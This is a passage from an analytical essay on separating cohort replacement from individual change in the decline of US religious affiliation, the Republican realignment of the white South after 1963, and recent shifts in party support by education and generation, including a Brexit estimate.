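Even if every cohort had stayed as religious as it was in 2020, replacement would have continued the decline. About 56 percent of people entering adulthood identify with a religion, compared with about 85 percent of the oldest adults and 70 percent of all adults. By the turnover formula, replacement should lower the religious share by 0.4 percentage point a year, or 2 points in five years. Immigration hardly affects this, since Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of immigrants are unaffiliated, close to the figure for all adults.

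Older estimates based on quite different measures are close to the same number. Voas and Chaves's cohort replacement effects since 1988 average 2.2 points per five years for strong affiliation and 1.75 for monthly attendance. The part of the rise in "no religion" that Hout and Fischer attribute to cohort replacement averages 1.7 points per five years.

Even a good survey could miss a fall of 2 points. If an annual survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of 1.8 points, the difference between two such surveys has a margin of about 2.5 points, so a comparison of 2020 with 2025 could easily show no significant change, or even a small rise. Fitting a trend line through all six annual surveys helps, but it would still detect a 2-point fall less than half the time. Two studies the size of the Religious Landscape Study, each with a margin of 0.8 point, would be enough, but Pew has carried out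 only one since 2020.

During the pause, adults may therefore have stopped leaving, which would have removed roughly half of the earlier decline, while the half that came from replacement continued but was too small to see. That would make Gallup's jump in 2025 less odd. A rise of two or three points is far too fast for replacement in a single year, but it is about what replacement should have produced over the previous four or five years.

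The 2026 figures slightly weaken this explanation. Over six years, replacement should have lowered the share with a religion by 2.4 points, to about 67.6 percent instead of 70. Seven annual surveys of the assumed size would detect such a fall nearly two times in three, so chance could still explain why it hasn't appeared. But some cohorts may also have become more religious by a point or two, which the cohort figures are too imprecise to show. Or the newest adults may still be following their parents' habits, in which case part of the decline has been postponed until they leave home.

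None of this explains why adults stopped leaving. Hout and Fischer found that the people who gave up a religion had mostly been weakly attached to it. By 2020 most such people may have already left, and the remaining members would have been less likely to leave. If so, departures could resume as the weakly attached members of the next cohorts grow up. The pandemic is another possible cause, because the pause began at about the same time, but it isn't obvious why closing churches would have made people less likely to give up their religion.

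### Forecasts

*Modeling the Future of Religion in America*, Pew's 2022 set of projections, starts from a 2020 population that was 64 percent Christian and 30 percent unaffiliated. It gives four possible results for 2070, depending on how many people switch religious affiliation.

| Assumption about switching | Christian in 2070 | Unaffiliated in 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| None after 2020 | 54% | 34% |
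| Continues at recent rates among the young | 46% | 41% |
| Rises with each generation, up to a limit | 39% | 48% |
| Rises with each generation, without a limit | 35% | 52% |

Even if nobody switched religious affiliation again, the Christian share of the population would fall by ten percentage points in fifty years, mainly because Christians are older on average than the unaffiliated. The pause does not make this scenario the most likely, because the scenario assumes that children raised as Christians remain Christians, and a quarter of today's 18- to 24-year-olds have already left Christianity. The pause is in departures among people who were already adults in 2020, while in the projections most switching happens before age 30.

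Burge also expects the decline to resume. According to National Catholic Reporter, he thinks about 45 percent of Americans will eventually be Christian, 10 percent will belong to other faiths and just under half will have no religion. His figures are close to those for today's youngest adults, of whom 46 percent are Christian and 43 percent unaffiliated. Whether or not he derived them this way, they describe a country in which cohorts keep their present affiliations, new cohorts are no less religious than today's youngest, and everyone older has died. That would take more than fifty years.

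In *The U.S. Is Retreating from Religion* (2017), the computer scientist Allen Downey used General Social Survey data and a model of generational replacement to predict that people with no religion would outnumber Catholics by 2020 and Protestants by 2035. The first prediction has come true in Pew's surveys, which found 28 percent unaffiliated and 21 percent Catholic in 2026. The second now looks doubtful, since Protestants were still 12 points ahead of the unaffiliated that year. Replacement adds about 0.4 point a year to the unaffiliated share and subtracts 0.47 point from the Christian share. Even if Protestants bore the entire Christian loss, the unaffiliated would not outnumber them until about 2040. For that to happen by 2035, adults would have to start leaving religion again.

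All three forecasts depend most on people who have not yet grown up. Voas and Chaves expect decline by replacement to reinforce itself, because less religious adults raise less religious children. If they are right, later cohorts will be less religious than today's 18- to 24-year-olds, and Burge's figure of 45 percent is too high. Pew Research Center points out that the decline will end only if today's young adults become more religious as they age or new cohorts are more religious than their parents. Religiousness among 18- to 24-year-olds has kept falling since 2014, but more slowly, which is a small sign that the second might be possible.

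If religious identification stays flat within each cohort and new adults resemble those of 2023–24, about 66 percent of Americans will identify with a religion in 2030, 4 points fewer than in 2020. Ordinary annual surveys can detect a difference of that size, so the answer should be clearer by then. If they still find 70 percent, either adults returning to religion or a more religious generation coming of age must have offset cohort replacement.

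## How the white South became Republican

From the 1870s to the mid-twentieth century, white voters in the eleven states of the former Confederacy backed the Democrats so reliably that people called the region the Solid South. The party there defended Jim Crow, the laws that segregated Black Southerners and kept most of them from voting. In 1960 every senator from the South was a Democrat. By 2018 all but four of the 22 were Republicans, as Kuziemko and Washington (2018) point out in *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?*

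Democratic presidents turned against Jim Crow. John F. Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, signed it as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It banned segregation in shops, restaurants and other places open to the public. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned racial barriers to voting.

Valentino and Sears (2005) report in *Old Times There Are Not Forgotten* that in 1956 fewer than 10 percent of whites in the Deep South (Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina) identified as Republicans, and fewer than 30 percent in the other six Southern states, the Outer South. By 2000, over 60 percent did in the Deep South and nearly 50 percent in the Outer South. White party loyalties in the rest of the country hardly changed.

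Presidential votes changed long before party identification did. *Partisan Dealignment in the Postwar South* (Beck 1977) reports that Democratic candidates won 66 percent of the two-party vote in ten Southern states in 1948, about half in each election from 1952 to 1968, and 29 percent in 1972. In 1975 Democrats still held 88 percent of the seats in those states' lower houses. *The Transformation of Partisan Politics in the American South* (Shaffer 2008) finds that as late as 1978, Democratic identifiers outnumbered Republicans by at least about two to one in every Southern state. A majority of white Southerners did not identify as Republican until the mid-1990s.

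### Too fast for replacement, at least in the 1960s

In the Deep South, Republican identification rose by more than 50 points in 44 years. Assuming a sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, replacement alone could produce that rise only if newcomers were on average almost 70 points more Republican than the people who died. In the Outer South the rise was about 20 points, and a gap of 27 points would have been enough. Replacement alone could therefore explain the rise in the Outer South but is very unlikely to explain the rise in the Deep South.

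The pace also varied. An earlier version of Kuziemko and Washington's study, *Why did the Democrats Lose the South?* (2015), measures Democratic identification among white Southerners relative to other whites. It fell by over two points a year between 1960 and 1970, did not fall between 1970 and 1980, and fell by an average of less than 0.4 points a year from 1970 to 2004. The fall in the 1960s was too fast for replacement alone, so many adults must have stopped calling themselves Democrats. After 1970 the change was slow enough that replacement could have caused all of it.

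### The same surveys, different answers

In 1977 two political scientists published different interpretations of the University of Michigan's election surveys from 1952 to 1972. Paul Beck divided whites who had grown up in the South into those who turned 21 before 1946 and those who did so later. He concluded that Democratic loyalty was weakening mainly because the postwar generation was replacing the older one. The younger voters increasingly called themselves independents, and Beck saw "little chance of a partisan realignment". His forecast had proved wrong by the mid-1990s.

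Bruce Campbell found conversion instead of migration or replacement, according to Shaffer, but Prysby says in *The Newest Southerners* that Campbell considered both replacement and conversion important. The two articles' conclusions may therefore have been closer than their reputations suggest.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as leaving a party. Among the older Democrats in Beck's study, only about half of those who voted chose the Democrat Hubert Humphrey in 1968, and only a quarter chose George McGovern in 1972. Most of them had defected by 1972 if defection is measured by votes, but Beck counted them as loyal because he studied party identification.

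He also counted people as independents if they first called themselves independent, even if they then said they leaned toward a party. A man who went from "Democrat" to "independent, but closer to the Democrats" would therefore count as a loss for the Democrats, even if he voted exactly as before. Counting leaners as independents can make a large difference. In a 2012 survey that Prysby analysed, 37 percent of Southern voters aged 67 and over were Republicans without leaners, and 53 percent with them.

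Beck's younger generation also gained new members over time, expanding from people aged 21 to 27 in 1952 to everyone aged 21 to 47 in 1972. Suppose that its original members were 70 percent Democratic at both dates and made up a quarter of the generation in 1972, and that later arrivals were 50 percent Democratic. The generation's Democratic share would fall from 70 to 55 percent without anybody changing party. Members changing party could produce the same fall, so researchers need narrower cohorts to tell the two apart.

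Later studies covered more of the change and found more of it among older people. According to Prysby, John Petrocik (1987) attributed much of it to older cohorts changing their party loyalties. Stanley (1988), in *Southern Partisan Changes*, used surveys from 1952 to 1984 and found that native whites, both young and old, accounted for the largest share. Prysby adds that the shifts among young and old were similar in size, but the younger generation contributed more to the total because it was growing. For example, if both generations become 20 points less Democratic and the younger one makes up 60 percent of adults, it accounts for 12 of the 20 points, or most of the change, even though the older one shifted just as much.

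Age groups can cause a similar confusion. Older Southerners were the most Democratic in the 1970s, but Prysby found that they were the most Republican in 2012. Some individuals had changed party, but the two groups also contained different people. Over half of the 2012 group were born after 1939, so they were adolescents or young adults during the civil rights era.

### How much older cohorts changed

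If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, whites who grew up in the Solid South should have stayed Democrats for life, and the party should have lost the region as they died. Osborne, Sears and Valentino (2011) tested this in *The End of the Solidly Democratic South* with data from the American National Election Studies (the continuation of the Michigan surveys) from 1960 to 2008. They compared whites born before 1936, who were at least 27 when Kennedy proposed his civil rights bill, with younger cohorts.

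The older cohort kept its Democratic identification longer, as the hypothesis predicts, but all the cohorts changed at comparable rates, which it does not predict. The two findings are compatible if the cohorts started from different levels of Democratic identification. For example, if the older cohort starts at 80 percent Democratic and the younger at 65, and both lose one percentage point a year, the older cohort keeps its Democratic majority for 30 years and the younger for 15.

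Osborne and colleagues concluded that replacement and change within cohorts both drove the realignment. More targeted studies of older cohorts during the civil rights era, and of younger cohorts after Ronald Reagan's presidency, were generally consistent with the impressionable-years hypothesis. More broadly, they concluded that only very large events disrupt party loyalty in adulthood, which would help explain why short panels find so few people changing party. But if older cohorts changed about as fast as younger ones, a strict version of the hypothesis can't be right.

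Ageing could also make every cohort less Democratic, so it helps to compare the South with the rest of the country. If ageing affects party loyalty equally in both regions, a fairly mild assumption, it can't explain why Southern cohorts became less Democratic relative to Northern ones.

Kuziemko and Washington made that comparison using the same surveys from 1952 to 1980. They measured how far Democratic identification fell after the spring of 1963 among Southern whites relative to other whites, then repeated the calculation with some groups left out.

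| Whites included | Relative fall in the South, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 14.0 |
| Without Southern residents born elsewhere | 16.4 |
| Without younger voters | 9.4 |
| Without either group, controlling for income and city size | 12.6 |

About two-thirds of the fall remains when younger voters are excluded, and nine-tenths remains in the last version. These estimates have margins of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. They also don't isolate people who changed their minds, because the oldest and probably most Democratic voters died between 1952 and 1980, so the figures still include some replacement.

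Kuziemko and Washington cite Osborne and colleagues to support the view that replacement was too small to explain the shift. That goes further than Osborne and colleagues did, who named replacement as one of the two causes.

The studies also used different cutoffs to separate old voters from new ones. In the 2015 version of their study, Kuziemko and Washington left out people born after 1941.

| Study | Surveys | Older group | Main source of change |
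|---|---|---|---|
| Beck | 1952–72 | Born by 1924 | Replacement |
| Osborne and colleagues | 1960–2008 | Born by 1935 | Both |
| Kuziemko and Washington | 1952–80 | Born by 1941 | Change among existing voters |

A woman born in 1930 who stopped being a Democrat in 1964 belongs to the new generation in Beck's study and to the old one in the other two. With a later birth-year cutoff, more of the change counts as defection by existing voters. A later cutoff makes more sense for measuring the response to civil rights, because this woman was already 33 when Kennedy proposed his bill and had probably been a Democrat for years.

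### The break of 1963

Kuziemko and Washington's main evidence comes from a Gallup poll question, first asked in 1958, about whether people would vote for a qualified Black candidate nominated for president by their own party. At first only about 10 percent of white Southerners said yes, compared with just under 40 percent of other whites.

Before the spring of 1963, white Southerners who said they would not vote for a Black candidate were about 20 percentage points more likely to be Democrats than those who said they would. Afterwards the difference was practically zero. Among the willing, Democratic identification did not fall relative to similar whites elsewhere, so the unwilling account for the whole relative decline up to 1980.

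Most of this shift happened between polls in August 1961 and August 1963. Cohort replacement changes only 3 or 4 percent of the adult population in two years, so it can't explain a shift of around 17 points among racially conservative whites. People's answers to the question that defined this group could also have changed, which would affect who was in it. To check this, Kuziemko and Washington used education, age, state and other characteristics to predict who would have said no before 1963, and the result held.

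Kennedy's approval among white Southerners dropped by 35 points between early April and late June 1963, while it stayed flat among other whites. In hypothetical match-ups, Southern white support for the Republican Barry Goldwater, a prominent opponent of civil rights legislation, rose from about 30 percent in March to about 60 percent in July.

Some changes of party in these years were temporary. In the first poll after the election of Kennedy, a Catholic, white Southerners who said they would not vote for a Catholic were about 27 points less likely to be Democrats than those who would. This gap did not persist. Some people may have left the party in 1961 and come back, but Kuziemko and Washington know of no panel survey that recorded white voters' racial views before 1963 and then followed the same voters, so the total amount of switching in both directions is unknown.

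White Southerners who left the Democrats also didn't usually join the Republicans, at least at first. Up to 1980, Republican identification in the South rose by only about a third as much as Democratic identification fell. Kuziemko and Washington therefore call the change a dealignment, a loosening of party ties. Valentino and Sears call it a realignment, but their data run to 2000, and each term fits the years it was used to describe.

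Green, Palmquist and Schickler's view of party as a social identity suggests why white Southerners might leave the Democrats without immediately joining the Republicans. If people choose the party that seems to be for people like them, a white Southerner could decide in 1963 that the Democrats no longer were, and still see the Republicans as the party of Northerners. He would switch only once the Republicans looked like a party for white Southerners. On this account, party loyalty is usually stable, and large numbers of people switch only if their picture of the parties changes. His children could start out as Republicans because they had no earlier loyalty to give up.

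### Migrants and new Black voters

Changes in who lived and voted in the South also affected its party balance. After 1960, more people moved into the region than left it, and those from the North were more likely to be Republicans.

Beck estimated the effect of migration on the Southern electorate of 1972 by removing people who had grown up elsewhere and, separately, adding back Southerners who had moved away. He found that migration had weakened the Democrats, but that the entry of Black Southerners into politics had almost cancelled this effect. He estimated the effect of their entry by calculating what the 1972 electorate would have looked like if 30.4 percent of Black Southerners had still been apolitical or attached to a minor party, as in 1952. He did not count Black Southerners who had changed party in the meantime.

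Migration can't explain the change among native whites. When Kuziemko and Washington left out Southern residents born elsewhere, the relative fall in Democratic identification grew from 14.0 to 16.4 points. But their method counts the Southern-born children of Northern migrants as natives, so migration may have contributed somewhat more in later decades, when those children could vote.

Black enfranchisement worked in the opposite direction. Suppose that white voters go from 70 to 50 percent Democratic, while Black voters, who are 90 percent Democratic, grow from none of the electorate to a fifth. The overall Democratic share falls only to 58 percent, which understates the change among whites by two-fifths. This helps explain why Democrats kept winning state elections for so long. Wright (2020) argues in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South* that the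 Voting Rights Act led to twenty-five years of competitive politics, with strong coalitions of Black and white Democrats, before the Republican gains of the 1990s.

Black Southerners also changed their minds about the parties. In 1960 most of them had no opinion on school integration or saw no difference between the parties on it. Those who did see a difference thought, by four to one, that the Republicans were less opposed to integration. By 1964, three-fifths of all Black respondents considered the Democrats more favourable to it. The growth in Black Democratic voting therefore came from both new voters and people who had changed their loyalties.

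### When the party moves and the voter stays put

Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders changed their positions on race first and voters then chose parties based on those positions. On this account, racially conservative white Southerners felt that the Democrats had betrayed them and could leave the party without changing any of their opinions.

The parties changed their positions on civil rights. In the congressional votes on civil rights in 1957 and 1960, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote no, even within the South. In 1964 they were more likely to vote yes. White Southerners noticed this change. In 1960, 10 percent of them thought the Democrats were more likely to push for school integration, and 17 percent thought the Republicans were. By 1964, 45 percent named the Democrats and 16 percent named the Republicans.

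Local politicians changed more slowly. In the House of Representatives, 83 of 94 Southern Democrats voted against the Civil Rights Act, and in 1966 white Mississippians could still vote for the segregationist Democrat James Eastland for the Senate. A voter could therefore reject the national party in presidential elections and remain a Democrat at home, which is one reason party identification lagged so far behind the presidential vote.

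It is less certain that voters' views stayed the same. Valentino and Sears found that whites' average position on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative moved only from 4.23 to 4.42 between 1972 and 2000, and the South hardly diverged from other regions. They also measured "symbolic racism", the belief that Black Americans' disadvantages come from a lack of effort rather than discrimination and that their demands are excessive. This measure stayed level or rose slightly.

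Symbolic racism became a stronger predictor of how white Southerners voted. In 1972, after controlling for other characteristics, those who scored high on it were no more likely to vote Republican than those who scored low. By 2000 they were 52 points more likely to. The link with party identification also strengthened, but more slowly. Critics object that the measure partly captures ordinary conservatism about government help, though the pattern remained when Valentino and Sears controlled for ideology.

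These data begin almost a decade after the break of 1963, so they can't show that opinions held steady through it. White Southerners did change their views on other questions. Their support for segregated neighbourhoods and for bans on interracial marriage fell sharply between the 1970s and the 1990s, and far more of them became willing to vote for a Black president. Some people could also have adopted their new party's opinions after joining it without changing the averages.

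Another theory is that white Southerners left because they became richer and had less use for the Democrats' economic policies. Income per person in the South rose from 60 to 89 percent of the national average between 1940 and 1980. But when Kuziemko and Washington controlled for income, the 14-point fall in Democratic identification did not shrink. In surveys from the 1950s, white Southerners also held views on economic policy much like those of other whites. Race explains less of the later change. When Kuziemko and Washington extended the period to 2000, racially conservative whites accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. Valentino and Sears found that general conservatism had also become more closely tied to party in the South.

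Even if the parties changed their positions more than voters did, a segregationist who was a Democrat in 1960 and a Republican in 1970 counts as an individual defector because he left his party, though he has not given up a belief. He would appear as change in a cohort plot of party identification but not in a plot of opinions on race. A Catholic who stopped attending Mass because the Second Vatican Council had changed it would be a similar case. Conversely, a segregationist could stay a Democrat and gradually come to accept the party's new position. A study of party identification would record him as stable even though he had changed his mind.

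A party can try to persuade former voters who left because their opinions changed. But if they left because the party changed its position on an issue, it can win them back on that issue only by returning to its old position. For the Democrats, that would have meant abandoning civil rights and the Black voters who had joined them.

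## Party change since the 1990s and forecasts based on young voters

People often predict that a party popular with the young will grow as older voters die. This prediction assumes that a cohort keeps the loyalty it forms early in life. *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach, 2021) uses a model of American presidential elections to estimate how much events at each age affect later votes.

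### A running tally of political events

In the model, every voter carries a running total of the political events they have lived through. Ghitza and colleagues measure those events with Gallup's presidential approval ratings, which start in 1937. Each year's score is the president's approval minus 50, with the sign reversed if the president is a Democrat. Eisenhower averaged 71 percent in 1960, so that year scores +21, in the Republicans' favour. Kennedy averaged 88 percent in 1961, which scores −38. The total is

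generational effect = Ω × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

Here x₁ is the score for the year when the voter was one year old, w₁ is the weight of events at that age, and so on up to the voter's present age. The multiplier Ω differs between non-Southern whites, Southern whites and minorities. The model adds this total to separate effects for age, sex, the particular election and the polling organisation.

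Suppose a Republican president has 70 percent approval for four years, and a Democrat has the same rating for four years two decades later. If events count three times as much around age 18 as in middle age, a voter who was 18 when the Republican took office ends with a score of 3 × 80 − 80 = +160. A voter who was 18 when the Democrat took office ends with −240, because they were at most two years old under the Republican, too young for events to count.

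Ghitza and colleagues estimated the weights from 215,693 survey responses covering the elections of 1960 to 2016. Events in early childhood hardly matter. The weights peak between the ages of 14 and 24, when events count nearly three times as much as they do later, and fall to zero at around 60. A generation's preferred party is close to fixed by 40. The model describes five generations of white voters:

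| Generation | Typical birth year | Main influences when young | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Deal Democrats | 1929 | Roosevelt | Democratic |
| Eisenhower Republicans | 1941 | Truman's unpopularity, then Eisenhower | Republican |
| 1960s Liberals | 1952 | Kennedy and Johnson | Democratic |
| Reagan Conservatives | 1968 | Carter's unpopularity, then Reagan and the first Bush | Republican |
| Millennials | 1985 | Clinton, then the second Bush's unpopularity | Democratic |

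White voters born in 1952 are consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more Democratic than those born in 1968. The best evidence for generational effects is visible without the model. When Ghitza and colleagues plotted white voters' choices in the five elections from 2000 to 2016, the peaks and dips came at different ages from one election to the next but lined up by year of birth. Ageing can't easily explain this pattern, because each cohort was 16 years older by the last election.

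The model works much better for non-Southern whites than for Southern whites or minorities. Among non-Southern whites it explains 59 percent of the variation, compared with 29 percent for a simpler model that has only election and group effects. The improvement is smaller among Southern whites, from 26 to 38 percent, and among minorities, from 32 to 43 percent. The generational effect is less than half as large for minorities. Ghitza and colleagues suggest that Black voters have been too consistently Democratic to show much generational variation, and that many Hispanic and Asian immigrants were not in the country during their formative years.

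Their approach relies on a clearly stated assumption that approval ratings capture what makes cohorts differ. They write that this approach resolves the age-period-cohort problem, but it would be more accurate to say that the assumption replaces the problem. If a cohort is more Democratic because fewer of its members are religious, the ratings do not capture that reason.

That assumption has become harder to defend. *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election* (Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman, 2020) predicted that Generation Z, the cohort after the Millennials, would lean only slightly Democratic, while polls appeared to show a stronger lean. The paper suggests that constant news may have weakened the lasting effect of events, or that approval ratings may no longer measure events as they once did. The second explanation seems likely in a polarized country,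 where a president whom half the public detests can still have an approval rating near 50 percent, which the model treats as nearly neutral.

People using the model can also mistake adults changing their minds for replacement. In 2008, 55 percent of white voters aged 18 to 29 chose Barack Obama, but in 2012, 54 percent chose Mitt Romney. Ghitza and colleagues attribute the reversal to newcomers who knew Obama's mediocre ratings better than Bush's very poor ones. But only four of the twelve birth years in that age group were new. To cause the nine-point fall in Obama's share alone, the newcomers would have had to be 27 points less favourable to him than the people they replaced. The researchers' graph shows nearly every cohort voting unusually Democratic in 2008, so much of the fall was probably a return to normal among people who were in the group both times.

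### How graduates and non-graduates swapped parties

Since the 1990s, American party loyalties have changed most along educational lines. The Washington Times (2018) reports Pew figures in which college graduates favoured the Republicans by 54 to 39 percent in the early 1990s and the Democrats by the same margin 25 years later. *Share of College-Educated Women in the Democratic Party Has Increased* (Survey Center on American Life, 2025) reports that 77 percent of Democrats had no degree in 1998, compared with half now.

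The change began earlier than those figures suggest. *Compensate the Losers?* (Kuziemko, Longuet-Marx and Naidu, 2023) combines 856 surveys covering about 2 million respondents. In the 1940s, each additional year of schooling made a person 3 points less likely to identify as a Democrat. That relationship held until about 1976, then weakened steadily and reached zero in 2000. Each additional year now makes a person 3 points more likely to identify as a Democrat. Four years of college therefore used to lower Democratic identification by about 12 points and now raise it by about 12. The overall balance between the parties did not shift when this began, because Democratic gains among more educated people roughly cancelled losses among less educated people.

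College graduates as a group could have changed sides without any of them changing party. Marginal Revolution's *What Explains Educational Polarization Among White Voters?* (2023) quotes a researcher who writes that college-educated white voters "have defected from the Republican Party" over 40 years, but graduates are not a birth cohort, and many joined the group during that time. Center for Politics reports that graduates grew from 16 percent of eligible voters in 1980 to 37 percent in 2020. Even if every graduate of 1980 had still been alive in 2020, and the electorate had not grown, 21 of those 37 points, or 57 percent of graduates, would have been new to the group.

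Kuziemko and colleagues held the mix of race and schooling at its late-1940s level to test whether rising education alone explained the reversal. The reversal remained, so having more graduates does not explain it by itself, but younger graduates may still differ from the ones they replaced.

The speed of the change is more informative. In *Educational Polarization in American Politics*, Zingher (2026) estimated each education group's size, turnout and vote at every presidential election from 2004 to 2024. All figures in the table are percentages.

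| Highest education | Share of adults, 2012 → 2024 | Turnout, 2012 → 2024 | Voted Democratic, 2012 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 13.1 → 9.7 | 32 → 37 | 66 → 35 |
| High school | 29.1 → 25.5 | 46 → 48 | 52 → 36 |
| Some college | 26.6 → 28.2 | 55 → 62 | 51 → 41 |
| Bachelor's degree | 19.7 → 22.0 | 66 → 78 | 44 → 54 |
| Graduate degree | 11.6 → 14.6 | 73 → 83 | 58 → 69 |

Democratic support among people with no education beyond high school fell by 16 points in twelve years. If a sixtieth of the group is replaced each year, replacement alone could cause that drop only if newcomers were 80 points less Democratic than the people who died. Many adults must have changed their vote, unless the members who voted at the end of the period were very different from those who voted at the start. The survey samples are small, so each figure could be off by several points, but errors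 of that size would not change the conclusion.

Zingher estimates that people with degrees supplied 38 percent of the Democratic Party's votes in 2012 and 55 percent in 2024. Recombining the numbers in the table suggests that roughly a third of the increase came from changes in group size and turnout, and two-thirds from changes in how each group voted.

### Voters who switched and voters who stayed at home

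A party can gain votes between two elections because people who vote both times switch to it (conversion), or because different people vote (composition). Composition is broader than cohort replacement because it also includes adults who start or stop voting. An Obama voter who doesn't vote in the next election, for example, changes the composition of the electorate.

Hill, Hopkins and Huber estimated how much of the change between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections came from changes in who voted and how much came from voters switching parties. They matched precinct results to the turnout records of 37 million registered voters in six important states. Both sources mattered, but the balance between them varied by state, which a national average or an account of one typical voter would have hidden.

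Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, come closest to measuring replacement and defection side by side. They tracked voters' addresses and registered parties from 2008 to 2020 in the states that record party, and found that people moving house was not the main reason Democrats and Republicans increasingly live apart. The Democrats gained mainly through generational turnover as new voters registered, which made some places more solidly Democratic, and lost mainly because existing voters left the party, which made other places more Republican. Young, female and non-white voters contributed most to the gains, and white and older voters to the losses.

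Registration probably lags behind people's loyalties, as party identification lagged behind votes in the South, so some of the older voters who left may have been voting Republican for years. Few people change party in any short period. Pew Research Center's *Voters Rarely Switch Parties, but Recent Shifts Further Educational, Racial Divergence* reports that since 2018 white voters without a degree have been more likely to stay with the Republicans, and white graduates with the Democrats. Such differences can widen the political gap between two groups even when few people leave their party.

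For 2016 to 2024, Shepherd, in *Diploma Divide, Rural Revolt, or Racial Realignment?*, used a national panel that interviewed the same people around three presidential elections, with 2,070 of them remaining in 2024. Because he compares people's choices between the two main parties in 2016 and 2024, changes in turnout do not enter the result. Among people who had voted the same way in 2016, these groups differed in their chance of voting for the Democrat Kamala Harris in 2024:

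| Group | Difference in support for Harris, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Graduates, compared with non-graduates | +1 (not statistically significant) |
| Non-white voters, compared with white voters | just under −3 |
| Rural voters, compared with other voters | −4 |
| Rural white voters | −3 |
| Rural non-white voters | −9 |

Shepherd concludes that race and place, more than education, explain who changed sides. That is a fair reading of switching after 2016, but it has little bearing on the whole realignment, because much of the movement among graduates came before his panel began. Zingher estimates that Democratic support among people with graduate degrees rose from 58 to 69 percent between 2012 and 2016 and was still 69 percent in 2024. Shepherd's panel also leaves out everyone who was too young to vote in 2016, so it can't be used to test whether new graduates are more Democratic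 than older ones.

Shepherd finds no education gap in the votes of Black and Hispanic Americans comparable to the one among whites, but Kuziemko and colleagues find that non-white Americans' party identification also realigned by education. Both results can be right, because a person can stop identifying with a party well before voting against it. Hertz (2025) recalls finding in 2021 that Americans without degrees, of every race, were becoming less likely to call themselves Democrats, while the education gap in votes was still largely confined to whites.

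### Voters born since 1973

Fisher (2025) finds in *The Partisan Foundations of Generational Polarization* that age groups in American election surveys differed little in most presidential elections before 1992. Younger voters have been more Democratic than older voters since then, and the gap widened from 2004, when Millennials began to vote in large numbers. Fisher places the dividing line at the birth year 1973. People born since then have consistently supported Democratic presidential candidates more than people born earlier. The median voter in 2024 was 53, so people born since 1973 now make up about half of the electorate.

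Fisher expects American politics to change significantly as the younger half of the electorate replaces the older half. But in 2024, Harris did much worse among Millennials and Generation Z than earlier Democratic candidates had, though about as well as usual among people born from 1973 to 1980. Fisher's 2024 figures are for voting intentions, not actual votes. Still, Millennials were aged 28 to 43 by then, so the decline can't have come only from new voters with different views. The gap between the two halves narrowed but did not close.

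Joe Biden's presidency may also have affected the newest voters. After his first eight months in office, his approval among people under 30 never rose above 50 percent, and at one point it fell to 24. Ghitza and colleagues' estimates imply that an unpopular Democratic president should make people who were then between 14 and 24 lastingly more Republican, though a later unpopular Republican president would move them back toward the Democrats.

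Midterm elections such as those of November 2026 are a poor test of either idea. Graduates vote more reliably than other people, and Zingher notes that Democrats have recently done well when turnout is low. Democrats can therefore do well in a midterm because of who didn't vote, even if no cohort's views have changed.

### Three forecasts

In 1972 the Republican Richard Nixon won 70 percent of white voters aged 25 and over but only 53 percent of those under 25. No other election in Ghitza and colleagues' data has an age gap above 9 points. Anyone who assumed that the gap would last could have expected replacement to move white voters towards the Democrats by nearly 3 points a decade (17 points over 60 years).

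Republicans instead won three of the next four presidential elections, and *The Widening Gap* (Kohut 2008) reports that by 1984 the baby boomers' ideas were no longer so different from their elders'. Part of the cohort's Democratic lean survived, since people born in 1952 were still more Democratic than those born in 1968 when both were middle-aged. But people who reached voting age in the 1980s had grown up under Carter and Reagan, and they were more Republican than the boomers. The forecast would have failed even if the boomers had never changed, because it assumed that later young voters would resemble those of 1972.

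John Judis and Ruy Teixeira's book *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002) predicted a Democratic majority by about the end of the decade. It based this forecast more on growing groups, chiefly professionals, ethnic minorities and working women, than on young voters. It assumed that these groups would stay Democratic and that the party would keep a good share of the white working class. Obama's victories with 53 and 51 percent of the vote seemed to confirm the forecast, but Donald Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points in 2024.

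The groups that were expected to grow did grow, but that wasn't enough for Democrats, in large part because of older adults. Recombining Zingher's figures by education shows that if each education group had voted in 2024 as it did in 2012, changes in group size and turnout would have left the Democratic share almost unchanged, at 51.5 percent instead of 51.8. The actual share fell to about 48.7 percent. People with bachelor's degrees still leaned Republican in 2012, so having more of them didn't help Democrats. Education became an advantage only after graduates' votes had changed, and by then the party had lost more support among everyone else than it had gained among graduates.

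The same kind of forecast now worries Republicans. Pew Research Center (2024) found that white voters without a degree make up 51 percent of Republican voters, and that group is shrinking. Trump offset this in 2024 by gaining support among non-white voters without degrees, but Gulf Today's *These are blue collar voters the GOP needs to worry about* (2025) reports that polls during his second term show their support for him falling.

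In the 2016 Brexit referendum, Leave won by 1.27 million votes. In 2018 Peter Kellner, a former president of the polling company YouGov, estimated that deaths and new voters were cutting that lead by about 1,350 votes a day and would eliminate it on 19 January 2019. He assumed that every surviving 2016 voter would vote the same way again.

The calculation is easy to approximate. Suppose that 600,000 adults die each year and that 70 percent of them had voted, splitting 64 to 36 for Leave. Their deaths reduce Leave's lead by about 118,000 a year. Suppose also that 700,000 people turn 18 each year and that 60 percent of them vote, splitting 80 to 20 for Remain. Their votes reduce the lead by another 252,000 a year, so it disappears in about three and a half years. If only 40 percent of the new adults vote, this takes nearly four and a half years.

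No second referendum tested the forecast, and Britain left the European Union in January 2020, after an election that the Conservatives won on a promise to leave. Replacement pushed opinion in the direction Kellner expected. By 2025, people who thought leaving had been a mistake led in polls by more than 20 points. Over nine years, replacement at the two rates above would have given Remain a lead of only about 4 to 6 points, so some Leave voters and people who had not voted in 2016 must also have come to that view.

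### Using a generation gap as a forecast

Forecasters have several things to check before they treat a gap between young and old voters as a prediction. Fisher's expectation about people born since 1973 is a useful example.

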